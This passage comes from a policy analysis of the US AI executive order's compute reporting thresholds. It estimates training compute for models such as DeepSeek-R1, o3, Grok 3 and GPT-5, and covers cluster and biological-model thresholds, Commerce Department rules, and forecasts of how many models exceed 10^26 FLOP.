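That is about one thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 would have needed about 450 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. The formula's total is also consistent with DeepSeek's reported 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Dividing the total by those hours gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, or 35% of the H100's top 16-bit speed.

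DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) put R1's reinforcement learning at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Adding the two gives 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek's paper suggests that even this is too high. It lists 147,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, R1 and the data they needed, which comes to 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Estimating from the number of tokens gives a lower figure. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts eight operations per parameter for each token in reinforcement learning, two to generate the token and six to learn from it. R1-Zero wrote 512 answers in each of 10,400 training steps. If every answer had reached the maximum length, the total would have been about 211 billion tokens and 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of the compute used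 to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1:

| Test | What it covers | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider | Editing code | 53.3% | 61.7% |
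| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o1 score nearly the same in mathematics and competitive programming. o1 scores much higher on factual questions, perhaps because factual recall depends more on a model's size and pretraining than on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty accessing the model from China, so the test conditions may differ.

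### o1 and o3

Epoch AI lists both o1 and o3 as probably above 10^25 FLOP but gives no total for either. It considers GPT-4o the likely base model for o1, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. If it is, o1's total is GPT-4o's estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP plus the compute used for reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) puts that extra compute at "most likely" less than 20% of the base model's, which would keep o1 under 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

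To cross the threshold, o1 would have needed 2.2 times that much training compute. The method behind the GPT-4o estimate is off by that factor on average, and the choice of base model adds more uncertainty. Whether o1 crossed the threshold is therefore undetermined, although it probably did not.

When OpenAI announced o3, it showed a graph in which o3 had about ten times as much training compute as o1. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis covered, but Epoch AI argues that it must show reasoning training alone. The earliest version of o1 on the graph has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores around 25% on AIME, which would be unlikely if the axis included pretraining.

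The total for o3 then depends mainly on how much reasoning training o1 received. These cases all assume that OpenAI built both models on GPT-4o:

| Reasoning training for o1 | o1 total (FLOP) | Reasoning training for o3 (FLOP) | o3 total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^23, Epoch AI's estimate for R1 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining | 4.2 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^25 |
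| 20% of GPT-4o's pretraining | 4.6 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The last case is unlikely. Epoch AI puts the upper limit at 20%, and applies the same limit to o3. Reasoning training on the scale of the last case would have cost about $106 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that spending on this stage was still "small for all players", though he was presumably estimating his competitors' spending. However, Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, whose training compute is unknown.

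o3 came out after 31 March 2025 and so falls outside the count of released models. But OpenAI had opened applications to test it on 20 December 2024, according to the survey *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025). A version of o3 therefore existed while the order was in force, and any plan to take it past 10^26 FLOP could have been reportable.

### What counts as training compute

The order's text in the Federal Register refers only to models "trained using a quantity of computing power" and does not list which stages count. The EU's AI Act is more specific. Its Recital 111, an explanatory passage, covers methods meant to improve a model before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

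| Use of compute | The order | EU AI Act, Recital 111 | Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | Not specified | Included | Included |
| Generating synthetic data | Not specified | Included | Excluded |
| Training a larger "teacher" model | Not specified | Not named | Excluded |
| Failed runs and experiments | Not specified | Not named | Excluded |
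| Use after release | Excluded by "trained" | Excluded | Excluded |

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters, so the natural reading of "trained" includes it. Heim and Koessler nevertheless recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pretraining. They argued that the known relationships between compute and performance describe pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute, and that counting it would require developers to recalculate the total for every new version. Reasoning models have weakened the second argument, since o3's reasoning training could have used as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining.

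In the highest o3 case, whether the model crosses the threshold depends on what counts as training compute. Pretraining alone comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Reasoning training adds 7.6 × 10^25, which brings the total to 1.14 × 10^26, above the threshold. But by the eight-operation rule, a quarter of the reasoning compute goes to generating practice answers rather than learning from them. If that quarter is excluded as data generation, the total falls to 9.5 × 10^25, just below the threshold.

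Models increasingly learn from synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Generating this data took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. The article also says that the order excluded synthetic data, but that is one interpretation, because the order's text does not mention it.

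In **distillation**, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, as Llama 4 Maverick did with Behemoth. Of the two, only Behemoth appears on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Adding Behemoth's compute to Maverick's would raise Maverick's total from about 3 × 10^24 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. It would also count Behemoth's training run again for every model distilled from it.

Such a rule would be hard to apply when the teacher model belongs to another company. DeepSeek says some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek-V3 may have learned indirectly from those models. DeepSeek did not collect the answers on purpose and could hardly have calculated the compute behind them.

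**Failed runs and experiments.** DeepSeek's published cost for V3 excludes earlier research and trial runs. Including them would put R1 over the threshold only if they had used about 25 times as much compute as R1 and its base model together. Including such work would matter far more for OpenAI, whose estimated spending on research compute in 2024 would have paid for about 36 runs of 10^26 operations. If a model's total included all that research, it would depend more on the size of the company than on the model.

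Answering users' questions after release is not training, so the order's wording excludes it. A rule that included it would eventually cover any popular model. A model with 100 billion active parameters, for example, would pass 10^26 operations after processing about 500 trillion tokens, and its developer could not predict at the start of training when that would happen.

It is also unclear what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI does not count variants of Llama 3.1 405B separately, because they share compute-intensive pretraining. But it lists GPT-4o, o1 and o3 as three models, which it thinks may share a base. The order did not specify whether a fine-tuned version of a model above the threshold would need its own report, a point that California's later law addresses.

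### Is compute a good first filter?

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk, but none of these links is exact. They still prefer compute as a first filter because it is a single number, known roughly before training, that cloud providers can check without seeing a developer's code or data. Regulators would then test the models above the compute threshold and base any stricter duties on the results.

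The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar filter, requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude filter should trigger only light duties, and the order mainly required companies to report information.

Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) object in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that small models with suitable data can beat large ones. In their example, a model with 170 million parameters outperformed one with 3 billion at identifying objects in images, a skill with military uses. This is a good argument against treating every model below a compute threshold as safe, but a weaker one against Heim and Koessler's proposal, which concerns general-purpose models and leaves specialised ones to other rules.

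Epoch AI's article with the Google DeepMind contributors raises three objections that apply to general-purpose models as well. (Google is itself a developer that such rules would cover.)

Some training operations improve a model far more than others. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA. That would be about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the threshold, while o1 probably reached the same performance with less than half the threshold. The estimate is rough and includes the effect of o1 thinking longer when it is used. The gains from reasoning also vary by task, from large in mathematics to almost none on some writing tests.

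One possible response is to set a separate limit for post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, one of which would prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP and any training above 10^24 FLOP. But a limit low enough to cover efficient reasoning training would also apply to many more developers.

Epoch AI also objects that the usual count misses computing used for distillation, synthetic data and reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Developers can count some of this computing. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, follows the EU's guidelines and includes the 32 chips that ran judge models throughout each stage of reinforcement learning. Distillation is harder to count, for the same reasons as with Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.

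The remaining objection is that a model's abilities after release also depend on its tools and on how long it is allowed to think. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, makes the same Claude model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other software. *Scaling inference*, a LessWrong post, reports that o3 at its highest setting cost about $3,000 for a single task on the ARC-AGI reasoning test. Heim and Koessler propose testing models with their enhancements and repeating the tests periodically. Epoch AI suggests rules for particular applications or for whole companies.

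Epoch AI thinks a compute threshold can still help regulators identify which models deserve scrutiny. It expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute.

That defence works better for harmless models that cross the threshold than for capable models that stay below it. Later tests can release a harmless model from further duties, but nothing triggers those tests for a model below the threshold. R1 is a capable model that fell so far below the order's threshold that even lowering it tenfold, to the EU's 10^25 FLOP, would not have covered it.

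A threshold for training compute does not count the compute a model uses to answer questions, and this problem could grow if developers rely more on longer reasoning. Ord analysed OpenAI's published results in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* and found that a 100-fold increase in compute at the time of use typically improves performance as much as a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. He expects most further gains from reinforcement learning to require longer reasoning for each answer.

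## What the Commerce Department expected to collect, including clusters and biological models

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the order's thresholds for models and computing clusters. About seven weeks later it confirmed that companies had filed reports, but it did not name the companies or say how many there were. The official record therefore shows that companies were telling the government about planned training runs while the order was in force, but not which runs passed 10^26 FLOP.

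The order also required reports in two narrower cases. One covered computing clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, and xAI's Colossus plausibly qualified from September 2024. The other covered models trained mainly on biological sequence data, with a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. No model above the general threshold came out while the order was in force, but at least one above the biological threshold did. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, used about ten times the biological threshold.

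### The January 2024 survey

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls and industrial surveys, collected the first reports. According to its later proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm's note from the same day, reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in a speech that the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act to require this reporting. A White House fact sheet, quoted in Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024), emphasized the reporting of "AI safety test results".

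BIS chose which companies to survey, so receiving the survey did not mean that a company had crossed the threshold. By September, BIS had initial responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The fullest public statement about the reports is the Commerce Department's press release *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). In it, the department says that companies had reported the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models, and large clusters capable of such training. The release doesn't give names, the number of reports, or compute totals.

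More than one company had evidently reported plans by the end of October 2024. This fits evidence that Grok 3 was in training and that OpenAI may already have finished pretraining GPT-4.5. But the phrase "powerful models" doesn't specify an amount of compute, so companies may have described training runs that would stay below 10^26 FLOP. The test results are even harder to interpret, because a company needs a working model to test and nearly every leading model available by then was below the threshold. Some of the results were therefore probably for models that the order did not strictly cover.

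The public was unlikely to see the reports, because the Defense Production Act prohibits publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The survey was a one-time exercise, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) called a pilot when it announced a permanent system. Under the rule BIS proposed on 11 September 2024, a company would have had to email the bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquiring or building a cluster above the cluster threshold, or planning to do either within six months.

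The deadlines were 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. BIS would then have sent the company detailed questions about the training, the security of the weights and the test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. After its first report, a company would have had to file every quarter until it had confirmed seven times in a row that it had nothing to report.

If this schedule had applied throughout 2024, xAI's 15 July notification would have covered plans up to 15 January 2025. Grok 3's entire pretraining run fell within those six months, so BIS would have heard about the run about two months before all of Colossus's chips were working together.

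The draft also settled several questions that the order had left open:

- The duty applied to "conducting" a training run, which removes the doubt about whether "was trained" covered unfinished models.
- Training meant any process by which a model learns from data, including reinforcement learning after pretraining.
- A multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, as in the standard formula. Counting the pair as one would have halved every estimate of training compute.
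- The duty covered US citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and anyone located in the United States. A foreign developer such as DeepSeek would not have had to report work done abroad.

The draft still left a gap because it applied its threshold to a training run, which it defined as "any process" of learning, rather than to a model, as the order did. A developer might have argued that pretraining and later reinforcement learning were separate runs. Under the highest estimate for OpenAI's o3, the two stages exceed the threshold only when combined.

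BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024 and had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order.

### Between zero and 15 companies

BIS published its estimate of zero to 15 companies to show that the rule would not burden small businesses. It described all of the companies as well-resourced technology firms. The estimate covers models and clusters together, so it could include a cloud provider that trained no large models, and it doesn't show how many developers were expected to have a model above 10^26 FLOP.

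The lower end is surprising because BIS had been collecting survey responses for months and should have known whether anyone was above either threshold. It may have kept the range wide to protect confidential answers. BIS cited a public April 2024 article by Epoch AI for its statement that the model threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", so the government's published view of finished models came from the same outside estimates that everyone else was using.

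BIS expected the reporting to take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Across 15 companies, that averages about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work.

### What the AI Diffusion rule implied about existing models

The Bureau of Industry and Security used the 10^26 figure again in an export-control rule published on 15 January 2025, five days before the order ended. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, required a licence to export the weights of closed-weight models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) if training had taken that many operations.

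The rule describes models trained with 10^26 operations as "the next generation". It also states that no open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was known to have passed that figure, which agrees with the estimates for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

The position on closed models is less clear. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* (2025), an article in an AI policy newsletter, reports that, according to a leaked draft dated 10 December 2024, no closed model above the threshold was thought to exist.

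If the article is right, this is some evidence that GPT-4.5 did not cross the threshold in the summer of 2024, because the bureau that wrote the draft also collected developers' reports. The evidence is weak, because officials may have relied on public information to avoid revealing confidential reports, or may have meant only released models. Grok 3 had probably passed 10^26 operations by the date of the draft, but xAI was still training it.

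BIS's chip export rule shows more clearly what it expected. The rule let approved companies build clusters in many foreign countries up to a limit that rose each quarter. BIS set the limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need, so the limit for the first quarter of 2026 reflects its view of early 2025. That limit was 1.899 billion units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Transformer gives an H100 as 15,832 units, so the limit equals about 120,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster reaches 10^26 operations in 24 days. BIS evidently believed that the leading developers of early 2025 needed clusters that could cross the threshold in under a month.

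The rule counted fine-tuning and other later training towards the 10^26 operations, but not the collection and curation of training data. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, so it would have exempted more closed models as open models improved. Companies did not have to comply until May 2025, and BIS announced before enforcement began that it would rescind the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

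### The cluster line

The order set its threshold for computing clusters in operations per second rather than total operations. It applied to machines in one data centre, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Because the threshold used the theoretical maximum, utilisation did not affect whether a cluster had to be reported.

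The number format did matter. With 100,000 H100s, the two possible answers fall on either side of the line:

16-bit: 100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second

8-bit: 100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 2.0 × 10^20 operations a second

A cluster needed about 101,000 H100s to reach the cluster reporting threshold in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 51,000 in 8-bit. The order did not specify a number format. Its phrase "theoretical maximum" favours 8-bit, which is faster and can be used to train models, as DeepSeek did for much of V3's training. An owner with exactly 100,000 H100s could still have argued for 16-bit, which would have put the cluster 1% below the threshold.

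The proposed rule left this open too, but it excluded the higher speeds that chip makers advertise for sparsity. Counting those speeds would have lowered the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold at 8-bit precision to about 25,000, roughly the size of the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. The proposed rule also raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that the machines sit in one data centre, so it might have covered neighbouring buildings joined by fast links.

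Four clusters plausibly qualified by January 2025:

| Cluster | Chips | Peak in 16-bit (operations a second) | Peak in 8-bit (operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus, Memphis | 100,000 H100s, rising to 200,000 H100s and H200s | 9.9 × 10^19 to 2.0 × 10^20 | 2.0 × 10^20 to 4.0 × 10^20 |
| Meta's cluster for Llama 4 | More than 100,000 H100s | About 10^20 or more | More than 2.0 × 10^20 |
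| Google's Trillium cluster | 100,000 Trillium TPUs | 9.2 × 10^19 | 1.8 × 10^20 |
| Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona | 40,000 to 100,000 H100s | 4.0 × 10^19 to 9.9 × 10^19 | 7.9 × 10^19 to 2.0 × 10^20 |

Colossus is the strongest case. It exceeded the reporting threshold in 8-bit arithmetic from September 2024, and about 1,100 of the extra chips xAI was installing that winter would have been enough to put it over in 16-bit.

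Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in October 2024 that the company was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s. He did not say whether they were all in one data centre, and Meta later reported using 32,000 chips for Behemoth. Google announced its 100,000 chips as part of a single network, which may also have extended beyond one data centre. The range for the Arizona site is Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips used for GPT-4.5, and the lower part of that range falls below the threshold in either format. Microsoft owned the site, so it would have had to report the cluster, while OpenAI would have been responsible for any report on GPT-4.5.

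The order also covered clusters under development. In December 2024, Amazon announced that it was building one for Anthropic with hundreds of thousands of its own Trainium2 chips. The cluster would exceed the reporting threshold even in 16-bit arithmetic if most of the chips were in one data centre.

### The biological line, ESM3 and Evo 2

The order's threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data was 10^23 operations, about a third of what it took to train GPT-3 in 2020. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a 16-bit run of that size costs about $140,000. A university laboratory could afford that, so the threshold applied well beyond the large technology companies that BIS had in mind. BIS left it out of the proposed rule and said a separate survey would deal with it.

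EvolutionaryScale, founded by former Meta researchers, announced ESM3 in June 2024. The model was trained on protein sequences, structures and functions, and can generate new proteins. The company reported 98 billion parameters and 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 11 times the biological threshold. By the standard formula, that compute corresponds to about 1.8 trillion tokens. The training data contained 771 billion unique tokens, so each was used a little over twice on average.

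The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 on 19 February 2025. It built the model with Nvidia and researchers from Stanford and other universities. Evo 2 learns from DNA, and its largest version has 40 billion parameters and processed 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, each of which is one token:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

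Evo 2's training compute was about 22 times the biological threshold of 10^23 operations and a little over 2% of the general threshold of 10^26. Arc released the model a month after the order ended, but training almost certainly passed the biological threshold before then. Arc said it had used more than 2,000 H100s for several months, and 2,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform 10^23 operations in about a day and a half.

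Both developers could have argued that they did not have to report. The requirement applied to dual-use foundation models, which the order defined partly by broad training data and usefulness in many contexts. ESM3 and Evo 2 have enough parameters to fit the definition, but a model of proteins or DNA is a specialised tool. Still, a biological threshold would have had almost no purpose if the definition excluded such models, so the drafters presumably meant to include them. Arc could also have argued that the order covered "companies", but the proposed rule would have removed that argument by defining a company to include research centres and academic institutions.

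The threshold for biological models was based only on compute, regardless of what was in the data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, to make the model less useful for designing pathogens. This exclusion would not have affected whether the training run exceeded 10^23 operations.

### Developers covered at each date

The table shows which developers were probably subject to the order on its last day, in January, and which probably would have been in March if Trump had left the order in place. "Finished" means that pretraining was complete, whether or not the developer had released the model.

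| Trigger | Stage | 20 January 2025 | 31 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model above 10^26 operations | Finished | xAI; possibly OpenAI and Google | xAI; possibly OpenAI and Google |
| Model above 10^26 operations | Under way or planned | Probably xAI; possibly OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | xAI; possibly OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta |
| Cluster above 10^20 operations a second | Operating | xAI; probably Meta and Google; possibly Microsoft | xAI; probably Meta and Google; possibly Microsoft |
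| Cluster above 10^20 operations a second | Under construction | Probably Amazon | Probably Amazon |
| Biological model above 10^23 operations | Finished | EvolutionaryScale; probably the Arc Institute | EvolutionaryScale and the Arc Institute |
| Biological model above 10^23 operations | Under way or planned | None known | None known |

The rows for planned runs are the least reliable, because developers rarely announce a run in advance. xAI appears there because it said in February 2025 that it was preparing to train larger models than Grok 3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta appear because models they later released or previewed (o3, Claude Opus 4 and Behemoth, respectively) might have crossed the threshold. Google may well have had plans too.

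The table lists seven organisations for January 2025, excluding the biological models, which BIS left out of its estimate. Seven is within BIS's range of zero to 15, but only xAI clearly meets the general threshold.

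## How quickly the number of covered models would have grown

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A month earlier, Kumar and Manning had forecast slower growth, to 81 models by the end of 2028. By December 2026, only two released models, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, had public estimates clearly above the threshold. The real number is very probably higher, because most leading developers keep their training compute secret. But the public evidence suggests that developers enlarged their training runs more slowly than the forecasts assumed.

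### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI first estimated the size of each year's largest training run from the cost of the cluster, the computing power each dollar buys and the length of the run. It started from a cluster worth about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025 and a 100-day run. At $36,000 per H100, the middle of its price range, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 2.9 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, which is close to the hardware estimates for Grok 3.

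In the median scenario, spending on the largest cluster grows about threefold a year, performance per dollar grows 1.3-fold, and the length of the run grows by 13%. Multiplied together, these rates roughly match the historical trend, in which the compute used in the largest run grew 4.6-fold a year.

Epoch AI then estimated how the compute of each year's other models would be distributed below the largest. It expressed the compute of each notable model from 2010 to 2024 as a fraction of the largest run's. A few were close to the largest run, and many were far below it. Epoch AI adjusted this distribution so that the number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute would grow by 11% a year. It also assumed that the total number of notable models would grow by 18% a year, to 162 in 2030. For each year, it drew the projected number of models at random from the adjusted distribution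 and counted those above the threshold.

The count accelerates because the threshold is fixed while the largest training run keeps growing. When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, 10^26 FLOP was 22% of the largest known run. If the largest run grew 4.6-fold a year, that share would be about 5% a year later and 1% a year after that. Epoch AI expected 10^26 FLOP to be an average amount of compute for a notable model by 2030.

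| Date | Epoch AI, median | Epoch AI, conservative to aggressive | Kumar and Manning, median | Kumar and Manning, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 10 | Not stated | 7 | 3 to 11 |
| End of 2026 | About 30 | 10 to 80 | 24 | 12 to 38 |
| End of 2027 | 80 | Not stated | 47 | 27 to 81 |
| End of 2028 | Not stated | Not stated | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| End of 2029 | 235 | 61 to 528 | Not covered | Not covered |

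The wide range for the end of 2026 comes from three assumptions that Epoch AI varied together. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building, but investment in the largest cluster then levels off at $30 billion. Only one or two developers keep spending at that level, and three models a year come near the largest training run in compute. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030, and more than 50 models a year do so.

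In the early years, the count depends mostly on how many developers keep up with the leader. This matters less by 2030, when the threshold is so far below the largest run that most models above it use much less compute than that run. The total number of models and the spread of their training compute then matter more. Chip efficiency and the length of runs make little difference throughout.

Epoch AI checked whether the world could supply enough electricity to train all these models. Early versions of its projection required too much, so it lowered the assumed cost of the largest cluster in 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario. Even then, training would need around 50 gigawatts, half of what Epoch AI expected all AI data centres to have. When Epoch AI tested the method using data up to 2022, its predictions for 2024 were off by an average of five models per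 threshold.

Epoch AI counted only notable models that involved a new training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one. A regulator might count more variants separately and reach a higher total than these. Guidelines for the EU's AI Act, for example, treat a modified model as a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning started from the world's total supply of AI computing rather than from the largest run. They had two estimates of its annual growth, 3.4-fold from one source and 6.3-fold from historical data. They averaged the two, giving the lower figure three times as much weight, and got 4.1-fold. They then assigned 40% of the supply to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They left the rest for research experiments, serving users and other purposes.

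Kumar and Manning divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, the models in Epoch AI's dataset used a total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra accounted for 37% of that. About 90% of the total went to models with at least a tenth of Ultra's compute, and about 9% to models with between a hundredth and a tenth. For future years, they let the largest model use anywhere from 5% to 50% of the total, then added models of each size until that size's share was used up.

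The two forecasts are close for 2025 and 2026 but differ by a factor of 1.7 by the end of 2027. Kumar and Manning assumed slower growth in compute and a smaller share of it for training from 2027. They forecast 81 models by the end of 2028, which matches Epoch AI's median for a year earlier. The forecasts are not independent, since both rely on Epoch AI's data about notable models.

Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals contained all the actual counts for 2020 to 2023. This is a weaker test than Epoch AI's because Kumar and Manning fitted their model to data from those same years.

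### Counts above 10^26 in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 entries. Only two of them, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning also wrote that two public models were estimated to be above 10^26. Claude Opus 4 had not been released yet, so their second model may have been GPT-4.5, which is below the threshold on Epoch AI's later list.

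The following table adds later models, except o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are undetermined and have no published estimate.

| Model | Developer and release | Estimate (FLOP) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Above |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 to 5.7 × 10^26 | Undetermined |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26, probably too high | Undetermined |
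| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Above |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Undetermined |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | Anthropic, 2026 | 3 × 10^26, an outsider's guess | Probably above |

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, that is 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Reaching 5 × 10^26 would take either 57% utilisation, which is unusually high, or some training with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI based the hours on Grok 3's training and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up, so any error in the Grok 3 estimate would carry over. But 246 million hours would fall short of the threshold only if utilisation were under 12%.

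xAI indicated at Grok 4's launch that it had used as much pretraining compute as Grok 3. If both models share one pretraining run, Epoch AI's counting rule would treat them as a single model, and the number of models clearly above the threshold would fall from two to one.

Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Every earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing the old pattern would have taken about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone.

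Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning training let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning post-training could match one that had cost $200 million to pretrain. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more training data. Epoch AI thinks competition left too little time for either.

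It is still unclear whether GPT-5 crossed the threshold, because the upper limit on its compute, "less than GPT-4.5", depends on imprecise estimates for GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-5 was below the threshold, but if GPT-4.5 used 3 × 10^26, GPT-5 could have used half as much and still crossed it.

Epoch AI expected the reduction to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published GPT-6's training compute, so outsiders can't check this prediction.

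A 2026 summary by Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold per year since Grok 3, it would have reached about 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, 15 times Grok 4's total.

Compute figures for the newest models are only guesses. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov considered 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Fable 5.0 and guessed that a larger model, whose pretraining Anthropic had postponed to January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10^27. Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26, which implies that at least one did not, and Fable is a likely candidate.

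The number of developers is even smaller than the number of models. xAI has clearly trained a model above the threshold, Anthropic probably has, and OpenAI and Google may have. Neither forecast included the number of developers, though Epoch AI listed this as a priority for future work.

### Why the forecasts look too high

Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025 was 10 models and Kumar and Manning's was 7, but only two models were clearly above the threshold. Secrecy alone could explain the gap only if all six of that year's undetermined models named above had also crossed it, which would bring the total to eight. The evidence for several of them suggests they did not.

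There is also direct evidence that training compute grew slowly for most leading models. In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that most state-of-the-art models released since GPT-4 had used less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute. The largest runs grew much faster but did not always produce the best models. A developer could therefore build a state-of-the-art model without crossing the threshold.

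Developers did not lack chips. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could perform 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, or about 4.8 × 10^26 operations. At that rate, the site could reach the threshold in about six days.

Money was not the limit either. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost less than 2% of that.

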